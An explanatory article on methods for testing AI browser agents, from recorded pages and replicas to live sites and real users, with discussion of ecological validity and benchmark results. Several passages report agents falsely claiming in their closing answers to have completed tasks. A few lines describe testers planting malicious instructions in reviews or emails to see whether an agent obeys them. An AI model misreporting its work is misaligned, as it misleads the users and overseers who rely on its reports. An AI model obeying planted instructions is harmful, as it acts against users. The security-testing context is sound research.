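# Testing AI agents on live traffic and in sandboxed replicas

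## The ways to test an agent, from recorded pages to real users

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). A chatbot responds to a question about restaurants with text, but an agent can also open a booking site, find a free time, enter a name and submit the reservation, and the restaurant then holds a table. Before releasing an agent, developers want to know how often it completes such tasks correctly, and they can test it on the real booking site or on a copy.

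A *live site* is a website or service in real use that someone other than the tester runs. A *replica* is a working copy or imitation of a real service, which the tester keeps on their own server or inside a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside the test. *Production traffic* is the requests and responses exchanged while a deployed agent serves real users. What testers can learn about an agent's behaviour in deployment depends on which parts of the situation they left real, and they can mix real and artificial parts in many ways beyond choosing a live site or a replica.

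### Tasks, harnesses and judges

A model cannot click on anything without a *harness*, the software that connects it to its tools and runs it through a test. The harness affects the score, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. For example, AGI Inc's *AGI SDK*, a toolkit for testing browser agents, lets the tester choose whether the model receives a screenshot, the page's code or an outline of its elements, and how many steps it may take before the run ends. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their results on *ClawBench*, a benchmark of everyday errands on live websites, might have been different with another harness on the same tasks.

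A *task* consists of an instruction and a criterion for success. The example here is booking a table for four at a named restaurant on Friday at seven and asking for a quiet one. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers make several attempts and report a *success rate*, the share that succeed. Whether a given rate is good enough depends on whether the agent must succeed at least once or every time. If an agent succeeds in 75% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends measuring the chance that all attempts succeed when customers expect the agent to work every time.

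An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it succeeded. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may hold no reservation. In the runs reported in *WebPageBench* (2026), agents declared success far more often than they achieved it, according to a log of events on the page. A tester who owns the server can check with a short program that looks for the reservation. On someone else's server the tester can't do this, so a *judge*, either a model or a person, has to decide from the record of the run.

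Both methods make mistakes. A program may reject a valid result that comes in an unexpected form, and a model judge may misread the record. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with human reviewers on 93% of one model's runs and 85% of another's. Scores also depend on how much the check covers. The leaderboard of TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* scores a second set of 130 tasks. One model sent the right kind of final request in 48% of them, but the contents of the request fulfilled the instruction in only 18%. A restaurant reservation for the wrong evening would count toward the first figure but not the second.

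### One table, booked eight ways

The most controlled design uses **recorded pages**. A person books the table once on a real site while a tool saves every page and action. The model then receives the instruction, a saved page and the list of earlier actions, and has to name the next action, such as a click on "7:00 pm". *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks from 137 websites this way. The pages are real but old, no server responds, nobody else is present and no booking can result. The recording also fixes the order of steps, so a model that would set the date before the party size is marked wrong if the person did the reverse. Naming single steps is also much easier than completing a task. One model that Deng and colleagues trained got 52% of steps right on new tasks, but got every step right in only 5% of those tasks.

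A **self-hosted application** is a working web program that the tester installs on their own server. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. For the restaurant example, the tester could install an open-source reservation program and fill its database with sample restaurants. The software is real and responds to any sequence of clicks, including mistaken ones, though the restaurant and its other guests exist only as data. The tester can restore the same starting state before each attempt and afterwards check the database for a booking for four on Friday at seven.

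A **replica of a named site** imitates a service that the model may know from its training. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) presents replicas of 11 well-known sites, including OpenDining, which imitates the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. It follows the original's layout and booking flow, but it runs on the testers' own code and stores bookings in the browser's local storage. Availability and dates never change, so no other guest can take a table before the agent books it. The agent starts already logged in and meets no CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Testers can make a page load slowly or return an error by changing a setting in the web address.

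On a **live site used only for reading**, the pages, the server and the competing guests are all real, and a free table may be taken between two attempts. The tester controls little beyond the instruction, the browser and the starting page. The task stops short of a booking, so the restaurant is unaffected. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this design. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited its tasks and found that an instruction to "book" a hotel often meant only that the agent should find one. Browser Use's product demonstration, *Prepare a Restaurant Reservation*, goes further on the real OpenTable. The prompt tells the agent to choose a time, add a quiet-table request and stop before it accepts the terms, so only the agent's compliance with the prompt prevents a real booking.

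Zhang and colleagues put a technical barrier at that point, testing the agent on a **live site with the last request blocked**. A person first carries out the task to identify the message from browser to server that would commit it. During the test, software attached to the browser blocks only that message. The agent has to deal with the site's actual forms, logins and defences against bots, but when it presses "Reserve", the restaurant receives nothing. The tester therefore can't see how the site would have responded, such as with a confirmation or a notice that the table has just gone. The method also needs a single, identifiable final request, so Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with several irreversible steps.

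A program between the agent and the site can also change what the site sends back, which creates a **live site with altered responses**. The tester might mark seven o'clock as full, delay a page, or plant an instruction to the agent in a guest's review. Garg and colleagues object that live testers can't configure a production website to show a sold-out item or a fault on demand, but they can produce the same effect by rewriting the response. Everything else remains real, including the consequences, unless the tester also blocks the booking. Comparing runs with and without the change can show what it caused, although other things on a live site may have changed between runs.

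**Replay** requires an agent that is already in service. The tester takes the start of a real interaction from the agent's production traffic, such as a customer's request and the first list of free tables, and has a new model produce the next step. The tester chooses where the recording stops and which model continues. No server carries out the new step, so the tester learns what the model would have tried but not how the site would have responded. Replay closely resembles testing on recorded pages, except that the material comes from customers pursuing their own goals rather than people performing tasks for a dataset.

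The last design is **release to real users**. OpenAI has published a specification for a "Reserve" button in restaurant listings and for the reservation tool behind it. Once such a feature is live, real guests use it to book real tables, and a wrong date disrupts someone's plans. The tester still decides which version each user gets and what to log. Anthropic says its sources of evidence for its coding agent Claude Code include production monitoring and A/B tests, which give users different versions and compare the results, as well as tests that involve no users.

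### The two models: WebArena and WebVoyager

Most later benchmarks for web agents descend from one of two projects. The first, WebArena, appeared in July 2023 from a group at Carnegie Mellon University who thought existing test environments were too simple. They reviewed about 200 examples from their own browsing histories to decide which kinds of website to include, then hosted their own versions and filled them with data from real counterparts. They wrote 812 tasks and checked the result of each one rather than comparing the agent's actions with a fixed sequence of clicks. Their best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. The second project, WebVoyager (He and colleagues, January 2024), used live websites instead. It had 643 tasks on 15 sites and left out sites that demanded a login or a CAPTCHA. Its agent succeeded in 59.1% of tasks, and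 a GPT-4V judge agreed with human judges 85.3% of the time. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, cite a figure of about 90% on WebVoyager for one later agent. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reused the WebArena sites for long, tedious chores because product listings and review counts on real sites change too often to support a fixed answer. Other self-hosted benchmarks, such as REAL, replicated specific named sites. The best model in the original REAL paper reached 41%, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 75% on a larger set of items.

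### Why "live" and "sandboxed" are separate choices

Sorting tests into two categories leaves out a lot, as the restaurant example shows. Writers on the subject tend to do it because these two models are so prominent. Akkil and colleagues divide tests into sandboxed offline environments and live online ones, and *WebRetriever* (2026) divides them into offline and online settings.

| Design | Pages | What answers the agent | Other people | Effect of pressing "Reserve" | What the tester controls |
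|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Real, saved earlier | Nothing | None | None | Pages, route, correct answer |
| Self-hosted application | Real software, sample data | Tester's server | Only as data | An entry the tester can erase | Data, software, starting state |
| Replica of a named site | Imitation | Tester's code | Only as data | An entry the tester can erase | Data, dates, delays, errors |
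| Live site, reading only | Real | Site's server | Real | Outside the task | Instruction, browser, starting page |
| Live site, last request blocked | Real | Site's server, up to the last request | Real | None at the restaurant | The same, plus the final request |
| Live site, altered responses | Real except for the change | Site's server, through the tester's program | Real | A real booking unless the tester blocks it | The same as for reading, plus chosen responses |
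| Replay | Real, from past use | Nothing | Real but past | None | Cut-off point, model that continues |
| Release to real users | Real | Site's server | Real, including the user | A real booking | Version, share of users, logging |

The columns vary independently. In the tests of Zhang and colleagues, the agent runs in an isolated container, which is a sandbox in the ordinary sense, but its browser visits production websites. In REAL, the sites are imitations, but agents reach them over the public internet. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) borrowed tasks from REAL and dropped three because the imitation of Amazon was unreachable from its authors' network. It also dropped 12 live-web tasks because their sites blocked automated access or failed to load. Even specialists confuse the terms, and Zhang and colleagues wrongly describe REAL as a test on live websites.

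WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, fits neither category. It uses the unmodified software of ServiceNow, a commercial platform for managing office work, and its checks read the application's internal state, as they would on a self-hosted site. But the software runs on remote servers, and the tester cannot reset it to a fixed starting point. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) therefore rates realism, sandboxing and access to internal state as three separate properties. *StressWeb* (2026) uses different criteria, including whether a benchmark is realistic, whether runs are repeatable and whether the tester can introduce controlled disturbances.

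Testers also have to choose how to score a run. A replica lets them check the result directly, but that check may not be accurate. REAL, for example, can check a booking by comparing the browser's stored data before and after the run. *WAREX* (2025) reused all 112 of REAL's tasks but relied on a model judge because it found the judge more accurate than the stored-data check.

Because these choices are separate, a single project can combine them. *WebDS* (2025), a set of 870 data-analysis tasks on 29 websites, has a live version and a partial self-hosted version. *PersonaCUABench* uses the live web for finding information and replicas for actions such as ordering a meal. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends choosing an environment that suits the claim and reporting which environment produced the result. On this view, comparing two models requires matched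 conditions, which either a simulator or repeated paired live runs can provide, while a claim about robustness requires testing one agent under disturbances that the tester has declared and varied.

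## What ecological validity means for an agent test

Developers who test an agent on an imitation of OpenTable usually want to know what it will do on OpenTable itself. *Ecological validity* is the degree to which behaviour in a test setting represents behaviour in the setting of interest, so a test has it only in relation to a particular setting. It can also vary by behaviour. Runs on OpenDining, REAL's imitation of OpenTable, may represent quite well how an agent fills in a booking form but very badly how it copes when another guest takes the table first. Calling a test "ecologically valid" therefore means little unless the tester names the behaviour and setting it should represent.

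### Brunswik's term and what became of it

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s in a narrower sense. He studied how people and animals use cues they can perceive to infer facts they can't. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* gives the example of an observer guessing a stranger's age. Grey hair might be one cue. The correlation between the cue and the true age is the cue's ecological validity, the correlation between the cue and the observer's guess is its utilisation, and the correlation between the guess and the true age is the observer's achievement. In passages that Wolf (2005) collects in *Brunswik's original lens model*, Brunswik expects most single cues to have limited validity. A well-adapted organism compensates by using several interchangeable cues and giving the most weight to the most valid.

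Agents also depend on cues. On a replica, a "Confirmed" banner may appear exactly when the database holds a booking, so the banner has perfect ecological validity in Brunswik's sense. On a real site, the banner may appear even though the restaurant's own system has rejected the request. An agent that trusts the banner alone would then do well on the replica but worse on the real site.

Brunswik had a separate name, *representative design*, for his advice on how to run experiments. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, explains it as a sampling rule that lets researchers generalise only to the people and circumstances they have sampled. Psychologists followed the rule for people but ignored it for circumstances, which Brunswik called a double standard. Hammond's example is a study in which hundreds of participants judge the character of one person, and the researchers then draw conclusions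 about how well people judge others in general. A tester who has ten models book the same restaurant fifty times each, then generalises to other tasks, makes the same mistake, because all 500 runs sample a single task.

In 1939 Brunswik applied the idea to rats. Experimenters at the time used mazes where one path always led to food and the other never did, but animals outside the laboratory rarely meet such certainty. Brunswik made the reward uncertain and found that the degree of uncertainty affected learning. Replicas with fixed availability resemble the older mazes because the same clicks always lead to the same free table.

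From the 1970s psychologists increasingly used "ecological validity" to mean that an experiment resembles everyday life. Ulric Neisser warned in 1976 that artificial situations may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways. In 1977 Urie Bronfenbrenner instead defined the term as the extent to which the environment that subjects experience has the properties the investigator assumes. By that standard a laboratory is a good place to study how children react to a strange room but a poor place to study how they behave at home. The definition also implies that a perfect copy of a website can fail as a test if the tester wrongly assumes that the agent takes it for a working site.

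Hammond called the newer usage a corruption that confuses ecological validity with representative design. Araújo, Davids and Passos (2007) made the same complaint about researchers who had applied the term to a driving simulator. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is less critical of the change in meaning, since ideas evolve, but objects to researchers who use the term to tick off a requirement in their own work or to attack other people's.

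The vagueness of the term matters more than its history. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers who call an experiment "artificial" or "too simple" seldom explain what they mean. They cite a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century, in which Wesley Mills objected that cats in Edward Thorndike's puzzle boxes could not act naturally, and Thorndike replied that Mills had not identified anything concretely wrong with the boxes. Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers study attention in specific situations, such as baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room, instead of "real-world attention". For an agent, the equivalent would be booking on OpenTable from a guest's own account on a Friday afternoon. By this standard, anyone who objects to a replica has to say which missing feature would change what the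 agent does.

### Other kinds of validity, and looking real

*Construct validity* is how well a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Some WebVoyager tasks said "book" but only required finding a hotel, so a score on them has poor construct validity as a measure of booking, even though every page was real.

*Internal validity* concerns cause and effect within the test. Suppose one model tries to book a table on Tuesday and another on Friday, when most tables have gone. The second model may do worse because fewer tables are left, so the comparison has low internal validity. Restoring a replica to the same state before each run removes this difference.

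*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds under other conditions, such as different tasks, websites, models or dates. A finding that one agent is better than another at booking restaurants has some external validity if the same agent is also better at booking hairdressers and clinics. Some psychologists treat ecological validity as a part of external validity or use the terms interchangeably. However, a test can have ecological validity even if its results don't hold for other tasks. For example, a test on OpenDining might accurately represent behaviour on OpenTable but provide no evidence about booking clinics.

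*Surface realism* is how much the test looks like the target. A replica of a restaurant booking site can copy every logo and colour but still be unrealistic because a table is always free. A plain page with realistic availability, delays and refusals could represent deployment better, especially for an agent that reads an outline of the page's elements and doesn't see the colours.

### Four places where a test can differ from deployment

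Robotics researchers call the loss of performance between a simulator and the physical world the *sim-to-real gap*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the idea to language-model agents. They write the gap as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where π is the agent's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses actions, ψₛ is its score in simulation and ψᵣ is its score on the same measure in the real environment. An agent that completes 80% of bookings on a replica and 65% on the real site has a gap of 15 percentage points.

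To locate the causes, Liu and colleagues use the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step. At each step the agent observes something about the state of the world and chooses an action. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function gives the value of the result. A test can differ from deployment in any of these four parts.

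- **Observation** covers what the agent sees, including the user's request. Real requests contain typing errors and come in many languages, while test instructions are usually tidy and in English.
- **Action** covers what the agent can do. A deployed agent may have to choose among several tools with similar names, where the test offered one obvious tool.
- **Transition** covers how the world responds. Real services time out or return half of the data, while simulated ones tend to work at once.
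- **Reward** covers what counts as success. A test may count only whether the agent finished, while the user also cares about cost and delay.

Their main example, which concerns observation, gives error rates for five models that had to call tools after receiving instructions in different languages. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied a value in the user's language into a field that required English. All five made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is much rarer online, which suggests that poor comprehension was not the main cause.

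The size of a mismatch does not show how much it matters. Liu and colleagues say that transitions are often the most severe mismatch, yet they cite experiments in which changes to the reward conditions hurt performance most. Errors can also cancel each other out. If a replica makes booking too easy because tables never sell out, and its checker wrongly rejects some good bookings, the overall gap may be close to zero even though both the table availability and the checker are wrong.

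The four parts also apply to live tests. *An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The table compares Online-Mind2Web with OpenDining.

| Part | OpenDining, a replica | Online-Mind2Web, a live test |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Imitation pages with fixed dates; an instruction from the testers | Current pages of real sites; instructions from crowd workers and researchers |
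| What it can do | Book from an account that is already logged in | Browse from a given starting page, with an instruction not to use Google Search |
| How the world responds | The testers' code responds, with faults only when the testers add them | Real servers respond, but the testers left out sites with strong defences against bots |
| What counts as success | The right change in the browser's stored data | A judge's verdict on screenshots and actions |

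Online-Mind2Web comes much closer to deployment in its pages and in how the servers respond, but its criterion for success still differs from a user's. Xue and colleagues judged runs without relying on the agent's closing answer, because agents often make false statements there. But a user who asks for the cheapest flight may read only that answer. They also instructed their automatic judge, WebJudge, to fail an agent that types all the requirements into a search box when it should have set the site's filters. A user might be happy with the flight that the search found.

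### The argument for live testing

The case for testing on live sites has three premises: agents are deployed on live sites, their behaviour depends on details that replicas omit, and live tests include those details. If all three are true, live tests should predict an agent's behaviour in deployment better than tests on replicas do. Xue and colleagues reason similarly when they call for tests that approximate how real users use agents.

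Consumer browser agents are deployed on live sites, but an office agent may work only inside a company's own software, and an agent that books through OpenAI's reservation tool doesn't need to open the restaurant's website. Public websites would be the wrong test for either of these. Even for a browser agent, "live sites" is too broad a target. An agent whose users mostly order groceries sees different pages and makes different mistakes from one whose users mostly book travel, and a benchmark of popular sites may match neither.

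An agent's behaviour depends on some of the details that replicas omit. A test without CAPTCHAs cannot show how an agent would respond to one, and the results in Chinese show how much a change in the input can matter. But most of the omitted details probably make no difference. By Hammond's criterion, researchers should sample the features of an environment that would critically change the result if ignored. Finding those features requires running the same agent on the same tasks both live and in the replica. Once testers know that a missing delay or sold-out notice matters, they can often add it to the replica, so the premise that behaviour depends on omitted details supports better replicas as much as it supports live tests.

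The premise that a live test includes the missing details is the weakest, because testers often remove features that make deployment difficult when they also make testing difficult. He and colleagues, for example, left logins and CAPTCHAs out of WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web dataset, found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions, and built their benchmark from tasks that still worked. AssistantBench includes only questions whose answers stay the same over time, which excludes requests such as finding a restaurant table for tonight. Many live tests also stop before a purchase and lack the saved cards, past orders and half-finished baskets in a real user's account. Sites also change, so a live test includes only details that were present on the test date.

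Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need more support. A live test can have unrepresentative tasks, or a judge that counts failures as successes, and either flaw can distort the score more than an imitation page would. The argument does support a narrower conclusion. If two tests use the same tasks, harness and judge, and differ only in whether the site is real, the live test has one fewer source of error in predicting an agent's behaviour on that site.

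### Two live benchmarks that disagreed

*An Illusion of Progress* shows how much the other sources of error can matter. By early 2025 some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues doubted that agents were so capable, and ran six of them on Online-Mind2Web. At least two people judged every run from the instruction, the actions and the screenshots, and a third resolved disagreements.

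OpenAI's Operator succeeded in 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 in 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. Browser Use, which had a reported WebVoyager score of about 90%, got 30.0%, and SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, got 30.7%. Xue and colleagues conclude that several newer agents underperform SeeAct, but with 300 tasks the margin of error on a score of 30% is about five points either way, so the four are better described as performing about the same.

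Both benchmarks used live sites, so live pages cannot explain the difference. Xue and colleagues attribute it to the choice of tasks and the judging. WebVoyager covers few sites, and a language model wrote many of its tasks by varying existing ones. To find out how much browsing the tasks required, the team built an agent that could only write a Google query, open one of the results and look for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web. On Online-Mind2Web, it solved about half of the easy tasks, which take a person up to five steps, and 3% of the hard ones, which take at least eleven. A high WebVoyager score was therefore weak evidence that an agent could navigate websites, which is a failure of construct validity.

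The other problem was that WebVoyager's automatic judge, now running on GPT-4o, matched human judgments on an average of only 73.9% of runs on Online-Mind2Web, down from the 85.3% that He and colleagues had reported on their own tasks. It often counted failures as successes based on false claims in the agents' closing answers. It was also less accurate on long runs, which contain more screenshots than the model can handle well. WebJudge lists the task's requirements, then selects the screenshots relevant to them. With o4-mini, it matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs.

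Xue and colleagues compared their results with published WebVoyager scores but did not measure how much each cause contributed to the difference. A judge can raise the success rate by at most the share of runs on which it disagrees with people, which happens when every disagreement is a failure counted as a success. For Browser Use, the WebVoyager judge disagreed with people on 28.7% of runs. If its error rate was similar on WebVoyager's own tasks, judging could account for at most 29 of the roughly 60 points between the two scores, and the other 31 or more must have come from easier tasks or from differences in how the testers ran the agent. Xue and colleagues told agents not to use Google Search and stopped Browser Use after 25 steps, and either rule may have lowered its score.

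The benchmark probably represents ordinary use better than WebVoyager, since more of its tasks came from people and it covers nine times as many sites. But the paper reports no success rates from actual users, so it is unknown how closely the 30% and 61% figures match success rates in deployment.

Tests on replicas can also score agents too low. Xue and colleagues also reproduce results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 recorded runs that people had judged. On WebArena's self-hosted sites, people judged that Claude 3.7 succeeded in 55.1% of its runs, while the benchmark's official checks gave it 30.8%. GPT-4o got 42.3% from people and 25.6% from the checks. People ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, but the checks reversed that order. A tester who saw only the official scores might have blamed the artificial sites for a difference that came from the scoring.

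Later scores on Online-Mind2Web show that live tests aren't always harder, either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports that the model scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web and 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, which tests browser use on replicas. The tasks, scoring and model input differed, so the two scores can't isolate the effect of using live sites. A July 2026 tally by Steel.dev, a vendor of browser tools, repeats the pattern of 2025 with two live benchmarks. The best scores were 97.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 33.3% on ClawBench, achieved by different agents.

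Even on a single live benchmark, an agent's score can change with the harness or the judge. On *Online Mind2Web*, a leaderboard from Princeton University, GPT-5 scores 42% with one harness and 32% with another. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page lists an agent called Navigator at 78.7% according to human judges and 64.7% according to WebJudge.

### Matching the setting to the claim

Defenders of controlled tests can accept that replicas omit parts of deployment and reply that not every claim is about deployment. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* answers the objection that sandboxes sacrifice ecological validity by saying that controlled and live tests complement each other. Elsewhere the paper likens a controlled test to a wind tunnel, where engineers learn how two wing shapes compare under the same airflow, without any guarantee about conditions they did not test.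 Similarly, a replica can show that one model books tables more reliably than another with a given harness.

The conclusions a score supports also depend on what the testers allowed to vary. Suppose two models score 62 and 58. If they ran with the same harness in the same environment, the difference supports a claim about the models under those conditions. If each developer supplied its own harness, the scores compare two complete products, and the lower-scoring product may contain the better model. A researcher who wants to attribute the difference to the models needs the first comparison. A company choosing a product needs the second, and can reasonably run it on live sites, provided both products face the same mix of tasks and the same judge.

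The paper illustrates the environment's role in ecological validity with two tests of research agents. In BrowseComp, agents search the live web, so a wrong answer may be due to the model or to what the search engine returned that day. BrowseComp-Plus gives every agent the same fixed collection of documents, which makes the model's contribution easier to isolate, but it doesn't test whether an agent can cope with changing search results.

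The psychologist Douglas Mook made a more general defence of artificial experiments in 1983. Researchers often use a laboratory to find out what can happen, or to test what a theory predicts will happen there, rather than to estimate how often it happens elsewhere. If an agent on a replica obeys a malicious instruction in a restaurant review, the tester has learned that it can do so, and one clear case may justify a fix. Mook adds that artificial conditions sometimes strengthen a generalisation. An agent that can't book a table on a replica with no CAPTCHA, rival guests or delays will probably struggle on the real site, unless a fault in the replica caused the failure.

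The reply holds for claims about causes, possibilities and comparisons under stated conditions. It does not support a developer who tests an agent on a replica and then advertises how often the agent will succeed for customers. The model that does better on the replica also may not do better on the real site, because the replica omits conditions that may affect one model more than the other.

A claim about how often an agent makes an error in deployment needs the sampling that Brunswik asked for. Suppose a developer wants to claim that its agent books the wrong evening for fewer than one guest in a hundred. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no such error in 300 independent bookings would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 bookings without an error would support the claim at the usual 95% confidence. But the bookings would have to be a random sample of what guests ask for, at the restaurants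 and times they choose. Three hundred bookings at one restaurant would support the claim only for that restaurant.

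## How replicas are built and where they differ from the original

A site such as Amazon is too large to copy whole, so builders of replicas first choose a set of tasks, then build only the pages, data and functions those tasks need. That choice causes many of the differences between a replica and its original.

### How builders make a replica

*WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of building replicas. Over about five months, 57 contributors rebuilt 153 websites, including every site in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, and assembled 3,518 tasks for them. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, did most of the building, and people checked the results.

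To replicate a restaurant-booking site, the coding agent would open the real site in a browser and record how the pages look, which controls they have and how they link together. It would save the site's photographs or find similar ones, which can raise copyright and trademark questions. It would then fill a database with perhaps 50 to 200 restaurants, with their reviews and available tables.

The next step is to write the rules by which the site responds. When a guest presses "Reserve" on a real site, a server checks that the table is free, stores the booking and returns a confirmation. Each WebHarbor site has a small server program and a database that do the same. The coding agent attempts every task to find out what is missing. If it reaches a button that does nothing, it writes the missing function, restores the starting data and attempts the whole task again.

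The site also needs customer accounts, so WebHarbor's instructions to its coding agents call for four invented account holders per site, each with a password and a history such as past bookings, saved items and addresses. The histories let a tester ask an agent to do things like rebook a restaurant the customer went to last month.

Once the site works, the builders save a copy of its database, which software restores before each run. If a task mentions "next Friday", the builders also fix the date that the site treats as today.

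Finally, a reviewer writes a program that compares the database before and after the run to decide whether the agent succeeded. In the restaurant example, the program would check for one new booking with the right restaurant, party size, date and time, and fail an agent that also cancelled someone else's booking. The copy from before the run is stored where the agent can't alter it. Reviewers also compare the replica with the original and carry out each task themselves, usually in two or three rounds of one to two hours.

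### One REAL task from start to finish

Garg and colleagues gave REAL's replicas a simpler structure. The rules run as code inside the web page, and the browser's storage replaces a database. In one task on Staynb, an imitation of Airbnb, the agent has to rebook the user's most recent London stay with at least 4.5 stars, for 12 to 14 December, and send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier visit.

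The harness first opens a configuration page, which applies the tester's chosen delays and faults and gives the run an identifier. It then gives the agent the browser and the instruction. The agent has to find the right place among the user's past bookings, set the dates, make the booking and write the message. When the agent has finished, it opens a submission page, and the harness collects the stored data and any written answer.

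After the run, a program compares what changed with the values the testers expect, such as a new booking for the right place and dates. The agent scores 1 for the task if every value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. If the expected changes include a message to the landlord, an agent that books the right place but doesn't send the message gets 0. Exact matching works well for dates but not for the wording of messages, because many different messages would satisfy the user. For tasks that ask for information, a model judge grades the answer against written criteria. If a task asks for both information and action, the agent must pass both checks.

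In the original results from April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the top score of 41%, while GPT-4o got 14%. Agents often assumed that an earlier click had worked. For example, an agent that had to buy two items on the imitation of Amazon might put only one in the basket and then pay without noticing that the other was missing.

The newer scores on Stanford AIMS Lab's page, such as GPT-5's 61.8%, are hard to compare with these. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning is listed twice, at 41.1% and 71.8%, so changes in the tasks or the harness can move the same model's score by about 30 points. The page covers 233 items, and AGI, Inc.'s toolkit contains two versions of the task set, so different rows may use different tasks. Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* claims that its agent Nova Act performs better than other models on both versions, but Nova Act is eighth on the Stanford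 page, at 63.5%. AGI, Inc.'s *What is REAL Bench?* reports 99.8% for the company's own agent, but on 1,000 shopping tasks rather than the benchmark's 112 tasks.

### Looking alike and responding alike

A replica can resemble its original in two ways. *Visual fidelity* is how closely its pages look like the original's, including their layout, images, text and controls. *Functional fidelity* is how closely its responses to the agent's actions match the original's. For example, the same click should produce the same next page, stored change or error. In the Markov decision process, visual fidelity concerns observations and functional fidelity concerns transitions.

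In a pilot study of 26 replica sites, Wang and colleagues found visual defects in 13, such as photographs that didn't match their descriptions, and broken or shallow functions in 14, such as buttons that did nothing. Coding agents often missed these defects because a site can support its target tasks from start to finish even when the pages around them are wrong.

Replicas with similar amounts of code can look very different. The average WebHarbor site has 37 pages, about 1,320 images and 6,600 lines of code. The average site in CUA-Gym, another suite built by coding agents, has nearly as much code (5,900 lines) but only 14 pages and less than one image. CUA-Gym's imitation of Amazon is structured like a shop but shows landscape photographs instead of products. This could confuse an agent that works from screenshots, but would hardly affect one that reads only the page's text.

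### Linked, generated and reconstructed sites

Real errands often involve several services, as when a guest books a table on one site, receives the confirmation by email and adds the time to a calendar. REAL imitates all three services, but each keeps its data in the browser's storage for that site alone, so a booking on OpenDining doesn't by itself put a message in the imitation of Gmail. Grinstead, Kerschbaumer and colleagues built Zoo for errands that cross between services. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* describes how it runs email, identity management, shops, collaboration tools and web analytics in a single network. Testers can read the stored data of every service and restore them all to the same starting point. Zoo is mainly for security testing. For example, a tester could plant a malicious instruction in an email and then check the shop's records for an order that the user never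 requested.

Yuan and colleagues instead object that earlier replicas are too clean. Real sites interrupt visitors with advertisements, cookie notices and slow pages, and an agent tested without them may look more robust than it is. Their automated pipeline, WebForge, builds sites that include these interruptions. One language-model agent plans a task, and a second builds an invented website around it, using real text and images. A third repairs defects and adds the interruptions, and a fourth carries out the planned solution in a browser. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed this last step. This check removes broken tasks, but it may also remove valid ones that the fourth agent couldn't complete within 50 steps, which would make the benchmark easier. Gemini 3 Pro did best, completing 75.9% of all tasks and 58.0% of those at the hardest level.

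A WebForge site doesn't imitate any particular original, so nobody can check its responses against one. WebHarbor's sites do have originals, and Wang and colleagues compared four models on live WebVoyager and on their own replicas of the same 15 sites.

| Model | Live WebVoyager | WebHarbor, same sites | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
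| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

The four models ranked in the same order on the live sites and the replicas. Four models can finish in 24 orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But the gaps between models changed a lot. Orchard-4B led GPT-5.1 by 18.2 points on the live sites and by 3.8 on the replicas. A developer could have used the replicas to pick the better model, but not to estimate how much better it was.

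Wang and colleagues attribute the higher scores on WebHarbor to its having no blocked access or outdated tasks. In their experiments, changes to the real websites had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks obsolete. If they are right, part of the difference comes from faults in the live test. The replicas may also be easier, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

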